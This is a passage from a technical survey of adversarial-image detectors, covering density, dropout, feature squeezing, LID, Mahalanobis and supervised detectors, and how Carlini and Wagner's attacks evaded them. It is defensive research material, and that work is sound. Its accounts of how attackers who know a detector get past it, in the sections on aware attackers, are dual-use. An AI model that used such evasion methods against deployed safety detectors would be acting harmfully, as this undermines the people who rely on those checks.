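Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. They trained it on clean images, adversarial images and images with random noise about as large as the adversarial perturbations. The noisy images counted as harmless, so the detector could not score well just by detecting changed pixels.

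They used two versions of the basic iterative method. One stopped as soon as the label changed, while the other continued for a fixed number of steps and ended well beyond the boundary. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they tested the detector on SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC for the combined score was as follows:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
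| Fast gradient sign | 90.6% | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| Iterative, stopping at the label change | 97.2% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| Iterative, continuing beyond it | 82.1% | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| JSMA | 98.1% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.9% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| All attacks together | 92.6% | 85.5% | 90.2% |

The overall results for MNIST and SVHN are excellent on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale, but the CIFAR-10 result is not. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 85.5% would catch only about a fifth of the adversarial images at an FPR of 1%. Fast gradient sign was the hardest attack to detect on CIFAR-10, although the detector based on whitened pixels had caught it perfectly there, so the two detectors evidently respond to different traces.

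The detector needs both scores because dropout uncertainty misses most of the images that continued beyond the boundary. On CIFAR-10, only 4.0% of them had a higher dropout uncertainty than the clean images they came from, but 98.8% had a lower density. The attack had pushed them so far into the wrong class that switching off half of the activations no longer changed the label. Their density was still low because they remained where training images are rare.

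Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, later measured the two scores separately. These are four of the cases in which one did much better than the other:

| Dataset and attack | AUROC, density | AUROC, dropout uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, iterative beyond the boundary | 98.6% | 25.5% |
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 78.1% | 32.4% |
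| MNIST, JSMA | 68.8% | 88.7% |
| SVHN, fast gradient sign | 70.4% | 86.8% |

An AUROC below 50% means that the score tends to rank clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. In the extreme case, on CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues trained the dropout detector on fast gradient sign images and tested it on iterative images from beyond the boundary, and its AUROC was 2.65%. When they trained it on those iterative images instead, it reached 97.3%, presumably because it had learned to flag unusually low uncertainty. A single threshold on this score cannot catch both attacks, because high uncertainty suggests one and low uncertainty suggests the other.

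In all these tests, the attackers did not know about the detectors. Carlini and Wagner later made the density much less useful for detection by including it in their attack's objective.

### Squeezing the image

Dropout tests stability by disturbing the network, but a detector can also disturb the image. Hendrycks and Gimpel blurred it, and Yadav and colleagues added noise to late components. Li and Li found that simple blurring often undoes an attack. After they replaced each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 square, the correct label was among the classifier's top five predictions for 73.0% of the adversarial images, up from almost none, compared with 86.5% of the original photographs without blurring.

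Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector on this effect. A squeezer is an operation that removes detail a classifier should not need. They used three:

- Reducing the bit depth leaves fewer possible values for each pixel. For $b$ bits, the program multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by $2^b-1$, rounds it and divides by $2^b-1$ again.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small square around it, which removes isolated bright or dark pixels.
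- Non-local smoothing finds similar patches elsewhere in the image and averages them.

With one bit per pixel, every pixel becomes black or white. If an attacker raises a background pixel in an MNIST digit from 0 to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0. Rounding only lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean digits from 99.43% to 99.33%. It does not stop an attack that turns a few pixels from black to white, but median smoothing often does.

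The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each squeezed copy. If $g(x)$ is the list of softmax probabilities, the score for one squeezer is the sum of the absolute differences:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i}\left|g_i(x)-g_i(x_{\text{squeezed}})\right|$$

Suppose a classifier gives its three classes probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 for an adversarial image, and 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 after squeezing. The differences are 0.80, 0.80 and 0, so the score is their sum, 1.6. The score is 0 if squeezing doesn't change the probabilities and 2 if all the probability moves from one class to another. With several squeezers, the detector keeps the highest score.

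The threshold comes from clean images alone. Xu and colleagues expected most real inputs to be harmless and considered a detector with many false alarms useless for many security tasks, so they chose a threshold that at most 5% of the clean training images exceeded. They then tested the best combination of squeezers for each dataset on new images:

| Dataset | Squeezers | TPR | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
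| MNIST | 1 bit, median | 98.2% | 4.0% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, median, non-local | 84.5% | 4.9% | 95.7% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, median, non-local | 85.9% | 8.3% | 94.2% |

The true positive rate covers only adversarial images that fooled the classifier. On ImageNet, the false positive rate on new images was well above the intended 5%. The test set had only about 450 clean photographs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

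The thresholds show that adversarial images are much harder to detect among photographs than among digits. A score of 0.0029 was enough for an alarm on MNIST, but the threshold had to be 1.14 on CIFAR-10 because squeezing moved at least 57% of the probability to other classes for about one clean photograph in twenty. Median smoothing alone cut the classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 89.3%. Some clean images also have unstable labels, and a detector based on instability will raise alarms on them.

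Lowering the FPR made feature squeezing miss more attacks. Xu and colleagues compared their method with MagNet, a detector that uses autoencoders instead of fixed squeezers, by setting both to the same FPR. At an FPR of 0.40% on MNIST, feature squeezing caught 78.8% of the successful adversarial images and MagNet caught 95.6%. At 1.28% on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 61.9% and MagNet caught 50.5%. Cutting the false alarms on CIFAR-10 to about a quarter raised the share of attacks that feature squeezing missed from 15% to 38%.

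Detection rates also varied greatly with the attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught between 98% and 100% of the Carlini-Wagner images, but only 55.0% of those from the basic iterative method and 20.8% of those from fast gradient sign. Xu and colleagues suspected that the larger perturbations of these older attacks survive squeezing. Their measurements after median smoothing support this, since the classifier labelled at least 83% of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly but only 38% of the fast gradient sign images. An image that keeps its wrong label after squeezing gets a low score, so an attacker can evade the detector with a larger perturbation, though this makes the change more visible.

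Stability checks are still in use. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) applies them to models that compare images with text. Its detector records how strongly an image matches a set of general descriptions and how much these matches change when the image is transformed slightly. A small classifier then uses all these measurements to judge whether the image is adversarial.

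### Better measures of distance

Other researchers still compared activations with those of the training images but replaced the kernel density. Ma and colleagues showed how density can fail with an example in which a clean point and an adversarial point both had a density of 0.92. Each also had 50 neighbours within the same distance, and the average distance to these neighbours was the same. But the neighbours formed different shapes, so their number grew with distance at different rates.

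If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and in $m$ dimensions it grows by a factor of $2^m$. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses this growth to estimate $m$ around a particular point. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour and $k$ is the number of neighbours considered, the estimate is

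$$m(x) \approx \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1)+\ln(r_k/r_2)+\dots+\ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

With four neighbours at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the LID is about 1.7. At distances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, it is about 5.8, because most of the neighbours lie near the edge of the neighbourhood, as they do in a space with many dimensions.

An attack can change every pixel in any direction, while clean images vary only along their manifold. Ma and colleagues therefore expected adversarial images to have a higher LID. They estimated LID at every layer from random batches of 100 clean images, using 20 or 30 neighbours, and trained a logistic regression on the results. The AUROC for Carlini-Wagner images was 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. Density and dropout together scored 95.4%, 93.8% and 90.7% in the same test. As with the earlier detectors, fast gradient sign images were harder to detect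 on CIFAR-10, where LID reached 82.4%. Lu, Chen and Yu soon reported in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) that LID was ineffective against adversarial images made on a different network.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, changed the way of measuring distance. They averaged the activations $f(x)$ of each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$, and calculated one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the variation within all the classes. The detector then finds the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to a class mean:

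$$D(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This counts distance in standard deviations, as whitening does. An offset of 3 units adds 1 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but 9 where it is 1. An image can therefore be close to a class by ordinary distance and still look suspicious if the offset is in a direction where images of the same class rarely differ.

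The complete method first changes the image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class. In the researchers' experiments, this could separate normal and abnormal inputs more clearly. The method repeats the measurement at several layers, and a logistic regression sets each layer's weight. Storing one mean per class and one matrix per layer takes much less memory than keeping the activations of all the training images, which a kernel density estimate requires.

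Three research groups reported an AUROC for Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10, and their results differ widely. The density column includes a measure of uncertainty, which was dropout in the first two rows and the highest softmax probability in the others:

| Network and year of test | Density with uncertainty | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, 2017 | 92.2% | – | – |
| 12 layers, 2018 | 93.8% | 98.9% | – |
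| ResNet, 34 layers, 2018 | 55.9% | 82.2% | 95.8% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers, 2018 | 58.7% | 80.1% | 87.3% |

Feinman and colleagues ran the test in the first row, Ma and colleagues ran the second, and Lee and colleagues ran the other two. The density method fell from above 90% to little better than guessing. The missing dropout score cannot fully explain this, because density alone had scored 91.4% in the test by Ma and colleagues. LID fell by more than 16 points from a nearly perfect score. The later test used deeper networks and its own attack settings, and either could have caused the decline. In both comparisons, the newest method scored highest, and its inventors had run the test. An AUROC therefore describes how a detector performs with a particular network and attack much more than it describes the detector itself.

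The Mahalanobis detector transferred fairly well between attacks. With the ResNet, a detector trained only on fast gradient sign images had an AUROC of 93.9% on Carlini-Wagner images and 78.1% on DeepFool images.

### Sparse features in vision-language models

Researchers have since applied activation-based detectors to vision-language models, which respond in text to an image and a text prompt. An attacker can alter a photograph so that the model describes something that isn't in it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for such images.

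A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. The researchers trained autoencoders on activations from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, using 500,000 samples. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features and allows 64 to be active for each image token, which is the list of activations that represents one part of the image.

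SAEgis then needs a sample of attacks to find the useful features. If $a_{i,t}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at token $t$, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens where the feature is active, its score for an image is

$$\text{score}_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x)\cdot\log(1+n_i(x))$$

The score is high for a feature that is strong somewhere or active across much of the image. The researchers averaged each feature's score separately across 100 adversarial images and 800 clean ones, and kept the 256 features whose average increased most from clean to adversarial. For a new image, the detector counts how many of these 256 are active at each token and averages the counts over the tokens. The best version also averages over three layers: two early image-processing layers and the layer that passes the result to the language model. The detector raises an alarm if an image's average count exceeds the 98th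 percentile for a separate set of clean images.

The activations needed this extra step of selecting features. The researchers also tried the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a warning sign, but it hardly differed between clean and adversarial images.

When the training and test images came from the same dataset, SAEgis had an average TPR of 97.0%. A simpler detector, which compared each image's ordinary activations with the average activations for clean and adversarial images, reached 98.6%. SAEgis's sparse features did better when the kind of image changed. In one test, the researchers chose the features and threshold on medical images and then tested the detectors on ordinary photographs. The published precision and TPR imply that SAEgis raised false alarms on 10 of 100 clean photographs, and the simpler detector on 95.

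Changing the attack also affected detection. When features were chosen on an older attack, SSA-CWA, the version of SAEgis that used only the last of the three layers caught between 30% and 58% of the images from the newer M-Attack. Using all three layers raised this to between 90% and 99%. None of the attacks in these experiments was designed to fool SAEgis itself.

The intended FPR was 2%, but the threshold was based on only 100 clean images and was valid only for images like them. In the worst test of the three-layer version, again with medical images for calibration and photographs for testing, the published figures imply that 22 of the 100 clean photographs triggered an alarm. Clean photographs can activate more of the selected features than clean medical images do, so a threshold set on medical images can be too low for photographs.

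## Detectors trained on examples of attacks

Many detectors learn from images labelled "clean" or "adversarial", whereas feature squeezing needs no adversarial images to set its threshold. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) calls this supervised detection and counts the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues as an example. Lee and colleagues measured distances from clean images but trained the final logistic regression on both clean and adversarial images. The detectors of Li and Li and of Feinman and colleagues also combine measurements based on clean images with training on both kinds.

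In early 2017, three research groups trained neural networks on labelled examples to detect adversarial images, without specifying which differences to look for. Such a network can pick up traces that no researcher has thought of, but it may learn only the traces of the particular attacks in its training examples. Some later researchers therefore avoid using labelled attacks. The detector in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), for instance, compares each image with a fixed set of text descriptions.

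### An extra class for adversarial images

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial images. They had already developed a statistical test that could recognise adversarial images in groups, and they wanted a method for single images. Their MNIST network has ten outputs for the digits and an eleventh for the extra class. It raises an alarm when the eleventh output has the highest probability, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

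The training has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on clean images.
2. Attack this classifier to make adversarial versions of the training images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with the extra class as the label for every adversarial image, whatever digit it shows. Two thirds of each training batch are clean images and one third are adversarial.

The researchers then attacked the new network itself, using test images. Each attack could end with an alarm, with the correct digit or with a wrong digit, and only a wrong digit is a success for the attacker. The size of a fast gradient sign perturbation is the change to each pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

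| Attack | Alarm | Correct digit | Wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, size 0.2 | 99.78% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Fast gradient sign, size 0.3 | 99.93% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Fast gradient sign, size 0.4 | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
| JSMA, up to 80 pixels | 83.76% | 0.02% | 16.22% |

At size 0.2, these fast gradient sign perturbations changed each pixel about fifty times as much as the perturbation in the panda photograph did. The attack also only pushes an image away from its correct label, and may push it into the extra class. JSMA aimed at the most likely wrong digit, which may be one reason it succeeded more often.

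The extra class reduced the network's accuracy on clean digits from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. About 0.5% of clean digits triggered an alarm. After training on JSMA images, the network made many of its errors on clean digits by putting them in the extra class rather than mistaking them for other digits.

Grosse and colleagues also tested images that an attacker had made on a substitute network without the extra class. The defended network raised an alarm for 97% of the JSMA images, more than in the direct attack. For fast gradient sign images with a perturbation size of 0.1, it raised an alarm for only 55.7% but labelled another 42.7% correctly, so it misclassified only 1.6% without an alarm. A low TPR is less worrying if the classifier labels most of the missed images correctly.

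Wiyatno and colleagues describe a very similar network by Hosseini and colleagues, who trained it alternately on clean and adversarial images. Hosseini's team mainly wanted to stop adversarial images made using one network from fooling another, and tested their network only on MNIST and greyscale images of traffic signs.

### A separate classifier

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a second network to sort images into clean and adversarial. Its training set combined the original classifier's clean training images with adversarial examples made by attacking that classifier. The second network can filter inputs to an existing system without any changes to that system.

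On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the filter recognised at least 99% of the clean images and practically all of the adversarial ones, which came from the fast gradient sign method and a targeted version of it. In all of Gong and colleagues' experiments, the filter caught either nearly all the images from an attack or nearly none.

They also tried to get images that already fooled the classifier past the filter by altering them again, but the filter still caught all of them. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the second round used the same single-step methods as the first and so added another perturbation of the kind the filter had learned to recognise. When the researchers applied the second round to clean images, the filter classed nearly all of those as adversarial too.

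### A small network on a middle layer

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to one of the classifier's layers. The detector receives that layer's activations and outputs $p$, the probability that the image is adversarial. The researchers first trained the classifier as usual and made one adversarial image from each training image. They then froze the classifier's weights, so its labels stayed exactly as they were, and trained only the detector. For each image, training reduces the cross-entropy

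$$J = -\,y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 for an adversarial image and 0 for a clean one. If the detector gives an adversarial image a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. At 10%, the loss is 2.30, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

The classifier for CIFAR-10 was a 32-layer network that labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly. The researchers attacked it with fast gradient sign, the basic iterative method and DeepFool, using perturbations that people could not see. The detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate against those that cut it below 10%.

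These accuracies come from test sets with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, where random guessing gives 50%. They do not show how the errors divide between missed attacks and false alarms. An accuracy of 80% could mean a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, or a TPR of 61% and an FPR of 1%.

The best position for the detector depended on the attack. A middle layer worked best for the fast gradient sign method and the iterative method. Metzen and colleagues noted that this layer already contains fairly abstract features but still has the full spatial resolution. The deepest position tested worked best for DeepFool.

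The researchers repeated the experiment with larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, including bees, palaces and Persian cats. The detector was at least 85% accurate in every case except against the smallest perturbations from an $L_2$ version of the iterative method, where it did no better than chance.

In *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks*, Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal (2020) later used four detectors on different layers and raised an alarm if at least two flagged an image. On CIFAR-10, this caught 97.5% of fast gradient sign images, 94.2% of DeepFool images and about 85% of those from PGD and Carlini-Wagner. The best single detector caught 80.1% of the Carlini-Wagner images. The false positive rate never exceeded 0.12%. However, the fast gradient sign and PGD perturbations were of size 0.2, many times larger than those of Metzen and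 colleagues. Sivamani and colleagues also trained the detectors separately for each attack and left tests on unfamiliar attacks to future work.

### Perturbations that differ from the training examples

A defender cannot choose the attacks that a working system will face. Gong and colleagues trained their filter on CIFAR-10 images with fast gradient sign perturbations of size 0.03, about 8 brightness steps, and then changed the size:

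| Size of perturbation in the test | Adversarial images caught |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.30% |

A simple model can explain this sudden failure. Suppose the filter measures the strength of one kind of trace, which is 0 in clean images and 8 in the adversarial training images. Training might then put the boundary about halfway, at 4. A weaker perturbation that leaves a trace of 2.5 would fall on the clean side. If the adversarial training images had traces of 2.5 instead, the boundary would be near 1.25 and the filter would catch attacks of both strengths.

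Metzen and colleagues found the same pattern. Their detectors usually worked on perturbations larger than those in training, but not on smaller ones. This suggests training on the smallest perturbations that fool the classifier, but such training can fail. The ImageNet detector that did no better than chance had trained on small perturbations. Another detector, trained on perturbations from the same attack with a limit three times as large, was 78% accurate on the small ones. The researchers concluded that the small perturbations were detectable and that the problem lay in the training.

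Changing the type of attack can also defeat a detector. Gong and colleagues found that a detector trained on fast gradient sign images did poorly on JSMA images and vice versa, while one trained on both was more than 99% accurate on each. They compared training on one attack and testing on the other to training on CIFAR-10 and testing on SVHN.

Grosse and colleagues found that transfer worked in only one direction. A network whose extra class was trained on JSMA images caught 96.6% of fast gradient sign images with a perturbation size of 0.275. A network trained on fast gradient sign images caught only 9.6% of JSMA images and misclassified the rest. The two groups used different networks, and Gong and colleagues gave no exact figures for this test, so it is unclear why their results disagree. Perturbation size may have contributed, because the JSMA-trained network caught only 77.2% of fast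 gradient sign images when the size was 0.1.

The ten-class ImageNet experiment by Metzen and colleagues covers more combinations. This table gives the detector's accuracy, with the training attack on the left and the test attack at the top:

| Trained on | Fast gradient sign | Iterative, $L_\infty$ | Iterative, $L_2$ | DeepFool, $L_2$ | DeepFool, $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
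| Iterative, $L_\infty$ | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative, $L_2$ | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, $L_2$ | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, $L_\infty$ | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

Detectors trained on DeepFool, the strongest of these attacks, were at least 81% accurate on all the others. The detector trained on fast gradient sign, the weakest, was only 61% accurate on one version of DeepFool. Metzen and colleagues concluded that detectors usually transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

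There are exceptions to this rule. The detector trained on the $L_2$ version of the iterative method was only 63% accurate on the weaker fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks, while those trained on the iterative method did fairly well on DeepFool. Metzen and colleagues thought that transfer depends mainly on whether different attacks consistently produce similar perturbations, out of the many that would fool the classifier.

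Training a detector on several attacks widens its coverage, but doesn't show how it will handle an unfamiliar one. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that examines how activations feed into one another across layers. They trained one version on a mixture of attacks and tested it on each, but declined to call the result "attack-agnostic" because the detector had seen every attack during training. For a stricter test, they trained on attacks with full access to the classifier and tested on attacks without full access, and then did the reverse.

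Newer detectors transfer better to unfamiliar attacks, but still lose accuracy. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes each image by 51 numbers, such as the strength of its fine detail and the directions of its edges, and trains small classifiers on them. One classifier trained on Carlini-Wagner images was 99.5% accurate on that attack, but 86.2% accurate on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Its AUROC fell only from 99.9% to 99.2%, which means it still almost always scored adversarial images above clean ones. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a decision threshold that did not suit the new images. An older method in the same comparison, which uses the pattern of active units in the network, fell from more than 98% accuracy on familiar attacks to an average of 84% to 86% in the transfer tests.

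Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detector for vision-language models only on PGD images, and its AUROC on four other attacks ranged from 90.1% to 99.8%. A modest drop in AUROC can mean a large drop in TPR when the FPR is low. In one CIFAR-10 test, the AUROC for Carlini-Wagner images was 99.6% after training on that attack and 90.4% after training on PGD. If the scores for clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, the TPR at an FPR of 1% would fall from about 92% to 31%.

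### Attacks that target the detector as well

Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the classifier and the detector, who could give more weight to fooling one or the other. The detector had only learned to recognise images from attackers who ignored it, and at some settings its accuracy was close to chance while the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the images correctly.

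The researchers then trained the detector further on images from the aware attacker, which adapted to the detector and produced new examples as it improved. Afterward, the detector was more than 70% accurate whatever weight the attacker gave to each goal. However, the test used the same kind of attack as the training, and Carlini and Wagner later got past all three designs from 2017 with stronger attacks.

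Trained detectors remain vulnerable to attackers who know about them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUROC between 77% and 86% when they included it in the attack's objective. Four detectors based on distance, density or local dimensionality scored between 62% and 78% in the same tests. Under the bell-curve assumption, even an AUROC of 86% corresponds to a TPR of only about a fifth at an FPR of 1%.

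## How the first detectors fared against stronger attacks

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner retested ten detection methods. Eight were Hendrycks and Gimpel's whitened-pixel score, Li and Li's cascade and simple blur, Feinman and colleagues' density and dropout scores, and the three networks that Grosse, Gong, Metzen and their colleagues had trained on labelled attacks. The other two were a test for whole groups of images and a classifier by Bhagoji and colleagues that uses only an image's leading principal components.

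All the test images came from the $L_2$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, aimed at a chosen wrong label. The attacked networks labelled 99.4% of clean MNIST digits and 91.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each detector first faced an attacker unaware of it and then one with perfect knowledge of it. An attacker with limited knowledge, who must practise on a copy of the detector, is worth testing only if the first attacker fails and the second succeeds, because an attacker who can ignore the detector needs no copy, and partial access won't help where full access doesn't.

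### Unaware attackers with a stronger attack

Six of the ten methods did much worse against the attacker who didn't know about the detector than their inventors' tests had suggested. On MNIST, the trained detectors still worked. After training on images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, Grosse and colleagues' extra class caught 98.5% of such images and Gong and colleagues' filter caught 98%. On CIFAR-10, both had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of the adversarial ones, although Gong and colleagues had reported almost perfect detection of fast gradient sign images on that dataset.

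The detector of Metzen and colleagues also did worse against a stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner's version of it caught 99% of fast gradient sign and JSMA images, but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner images, with a false positive rate of 28%. They found the detector very hard to train, so better training might have improved its results somewhat.

Aldahdooh and colleagues point out that the study did not compare the detectors with one another. The different FPRs make a ranking difficult, so the last column of this table uses the earlier bell-curve assumption to estimate each detector's TPR at an FPR of 1%:

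| Detector | Dataset | TPR | FPR | Estimated TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 28% | 19% |
| Grosse and colleagues, Gong and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 40% | 6% |
| Li and Li, first stage | MNIST | 62% | 37% | 5% |
| Li and Li, first stage | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 40% | 3% |

Dropout uncertainty performed better. On MNIST it caught 96% of fast gradient sign and JSMA images with an FPR below 1%. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, making it the only method that did better on photographs than on digits, but Carlini and Wagner gave no FPR for the last two figures. The whitened-pixel score worked only on MNIST, because it depended on the digits' empty borders.

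### Why kernel density failed on CIFAR-10

The density score detected Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner compared each CIFAR-10 test image with its nearest adversarial version and found that the adversarial version had the higher density 80% of the time. The detector would therefore usually have rated the clean image as more suspicious.

This can happen because an attack that changes the label from "cat" to "dog" also makes the detector compare the image with training dogs instead of training cats. The clean image may have been far from most training cats, while the attack may have moved its activations well into the region of the dogs. Suppose the clean image has a squared distance of 2 from each of three training cats, and the adversarial image has a squared distance of 1 from each of three training dogs. With a bandwidth of 1, the densities are $3e^{-2}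 \approx 0.41$ and $3e^{-1} \approx 1.10$, so any threshold that catches the adversarial image also flags the clean one.

Carlini and Wagner thought the score did better on MNIST because it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and earlier work had found similar classifiers effective at protecting digits from attack. The choice of network may also have contributed, since their CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet and the method also did badly on a ResNet in the later test by Lee and colleagues.

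### Two descriptions of the cascade

Carlini and Wagner reported that Li and Li's complete cascade had false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. However, they described a cascade that raises an alarm if any stage flags the image, whereas Li and Li's own design raises one only if every stage does.

Suppose a cascade has five independent stages, each with the true positive rate of 62% and false positive rate of 37% from the MNIST test. If a flag from any one stage triggers an alarm, the cascade flags $1-0.63^5$, or 90%, of clean digits. If all five stages must flag an image, the cascade flags only $0.37^5$, or 0.7%, of clean digits, but it also catches only $0.62^5$, or 9%, of adversarial ones.

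Li and Li's thresholds avoid such a low TPR because each stage passed on at least 97% of adversarial images. Under the bell-curve assumption, however, the first stage would also pass on about 89% of clean digits, and five independent stages like it would raise alarms on 57% of all clean digits. This is only a rough estimate, because real stages are not independent and later ones train on harder cases. The FPRs of 92% and 98% probably do not apply to the cascade as Li and Li designed it, but a first stage this weak is a serious problem under either rule.

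### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner next searched for images that fool the classifier and the detector together. They found such images for every detector that they tested in this way, and the main difference between detectors was how much larger the perturbations had to be:

| Detector | Dataset | Average $L_2$ size | Compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.26 | 1.10 times |
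| Separate filter (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.31 | 1.13 times |
| Middle-layer network (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.227 | 1.34 times |
| Density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 3.81 | 1.86 times |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 3.68 | 1.80 times |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | about 5 times |

On CIFAR-10, the extra class and the separate filter raised the size of the change needed to fool the system by less than 5%. Li and Li's blur did not raise it at all. The classifier of Bhagoji and colleagues was hardest to fool when it used only the first 25 principal components of a digit. That version was almost three times as robust as the one that used all 784, but it was still easier to fool than almost any ordinary undefended convolutional network.

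A perturbation of size 3.81, spread evenly over an MNIST digit, changes each pixel by about 14% of the range from black to white, which is enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of size 1.1 changes each color value by about five brightness steps. Carlini and Wagner judged even these CIFAR-10 images indistinguishable from the originals, but they called dropout the only method in the study that was "not completely broken".

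The dropout result also shows how a weak test can mislead. The detector still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt, and it would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there. A better attack fooled it 98% of the time. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) describe this as a general problem in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*: researchers had proposed hundreds of defences against adversarial images, but only a handful had lived up to their claims, because weak attacks often miss adversarial images that exist.

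Keeping the detector's parameters secret gave little protection. Attackers who practised on a copy of the extra-class network, trained on different data, succeeded 98% of the time with perturbations of size 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same success rate against an unprotected network. Against the density score, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one with full access. Against dropout on MNIST, images made on a copy worked 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the perturbations were 15% larger.

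### Whether adversarial images share a distinctive property

Carlini and Wagner concluded that "no known intrinsic properties" separate adversarial images from ordinary ones. Their evidence supports this for the properties that the ten methods measure, since attackers could remove each one, usually with little added distortion. It does not prove that no such property exists. The fivefold increase in distortion needed to evade the dropout method on CIFAR-10 also suggests that some properties are much harder to remove than others.

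Images from attackers who ignore the detector often differ from clean ones. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats unusually spread-out activations and instability under random noise as typical of adversarial images, and uses both to test groups of images. This is compatible with the 2017 conclusion, because a sign can be common among images from existing attacks without appearing in every image that fools the classifier.

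Every image that fools the classifier gets a label that does not match what the picture shows. A person can see the mismatch, but a program that detected it reliably would have to find the right label despite the perturbation. Researchers had turned to detection in the hope of avoiding that problem. A theorem formalizes this connection between detection and classification.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

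Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers a classifier that can either label an image or reject it. The system is robust for a clean image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels that image correctly and if, for every image within $\epsilon$ of it, the system either gives the correct label or rejects. The theorem turns any such system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. The new classifier works as follows:

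1. Run the original system on the image. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that image.

Suppose the original system is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel value, and an attacker changes a photograph of a cat by up to 4. The search can change the image by up to 4 more, so it stays within 8 steps of the clean photograph. The system gives no wrong labels within that distance, so it labels any image it accepts "cat". The search can always find an accepted image, because the system accepts the clean photograph, which is within 4 steps of the attacked one.

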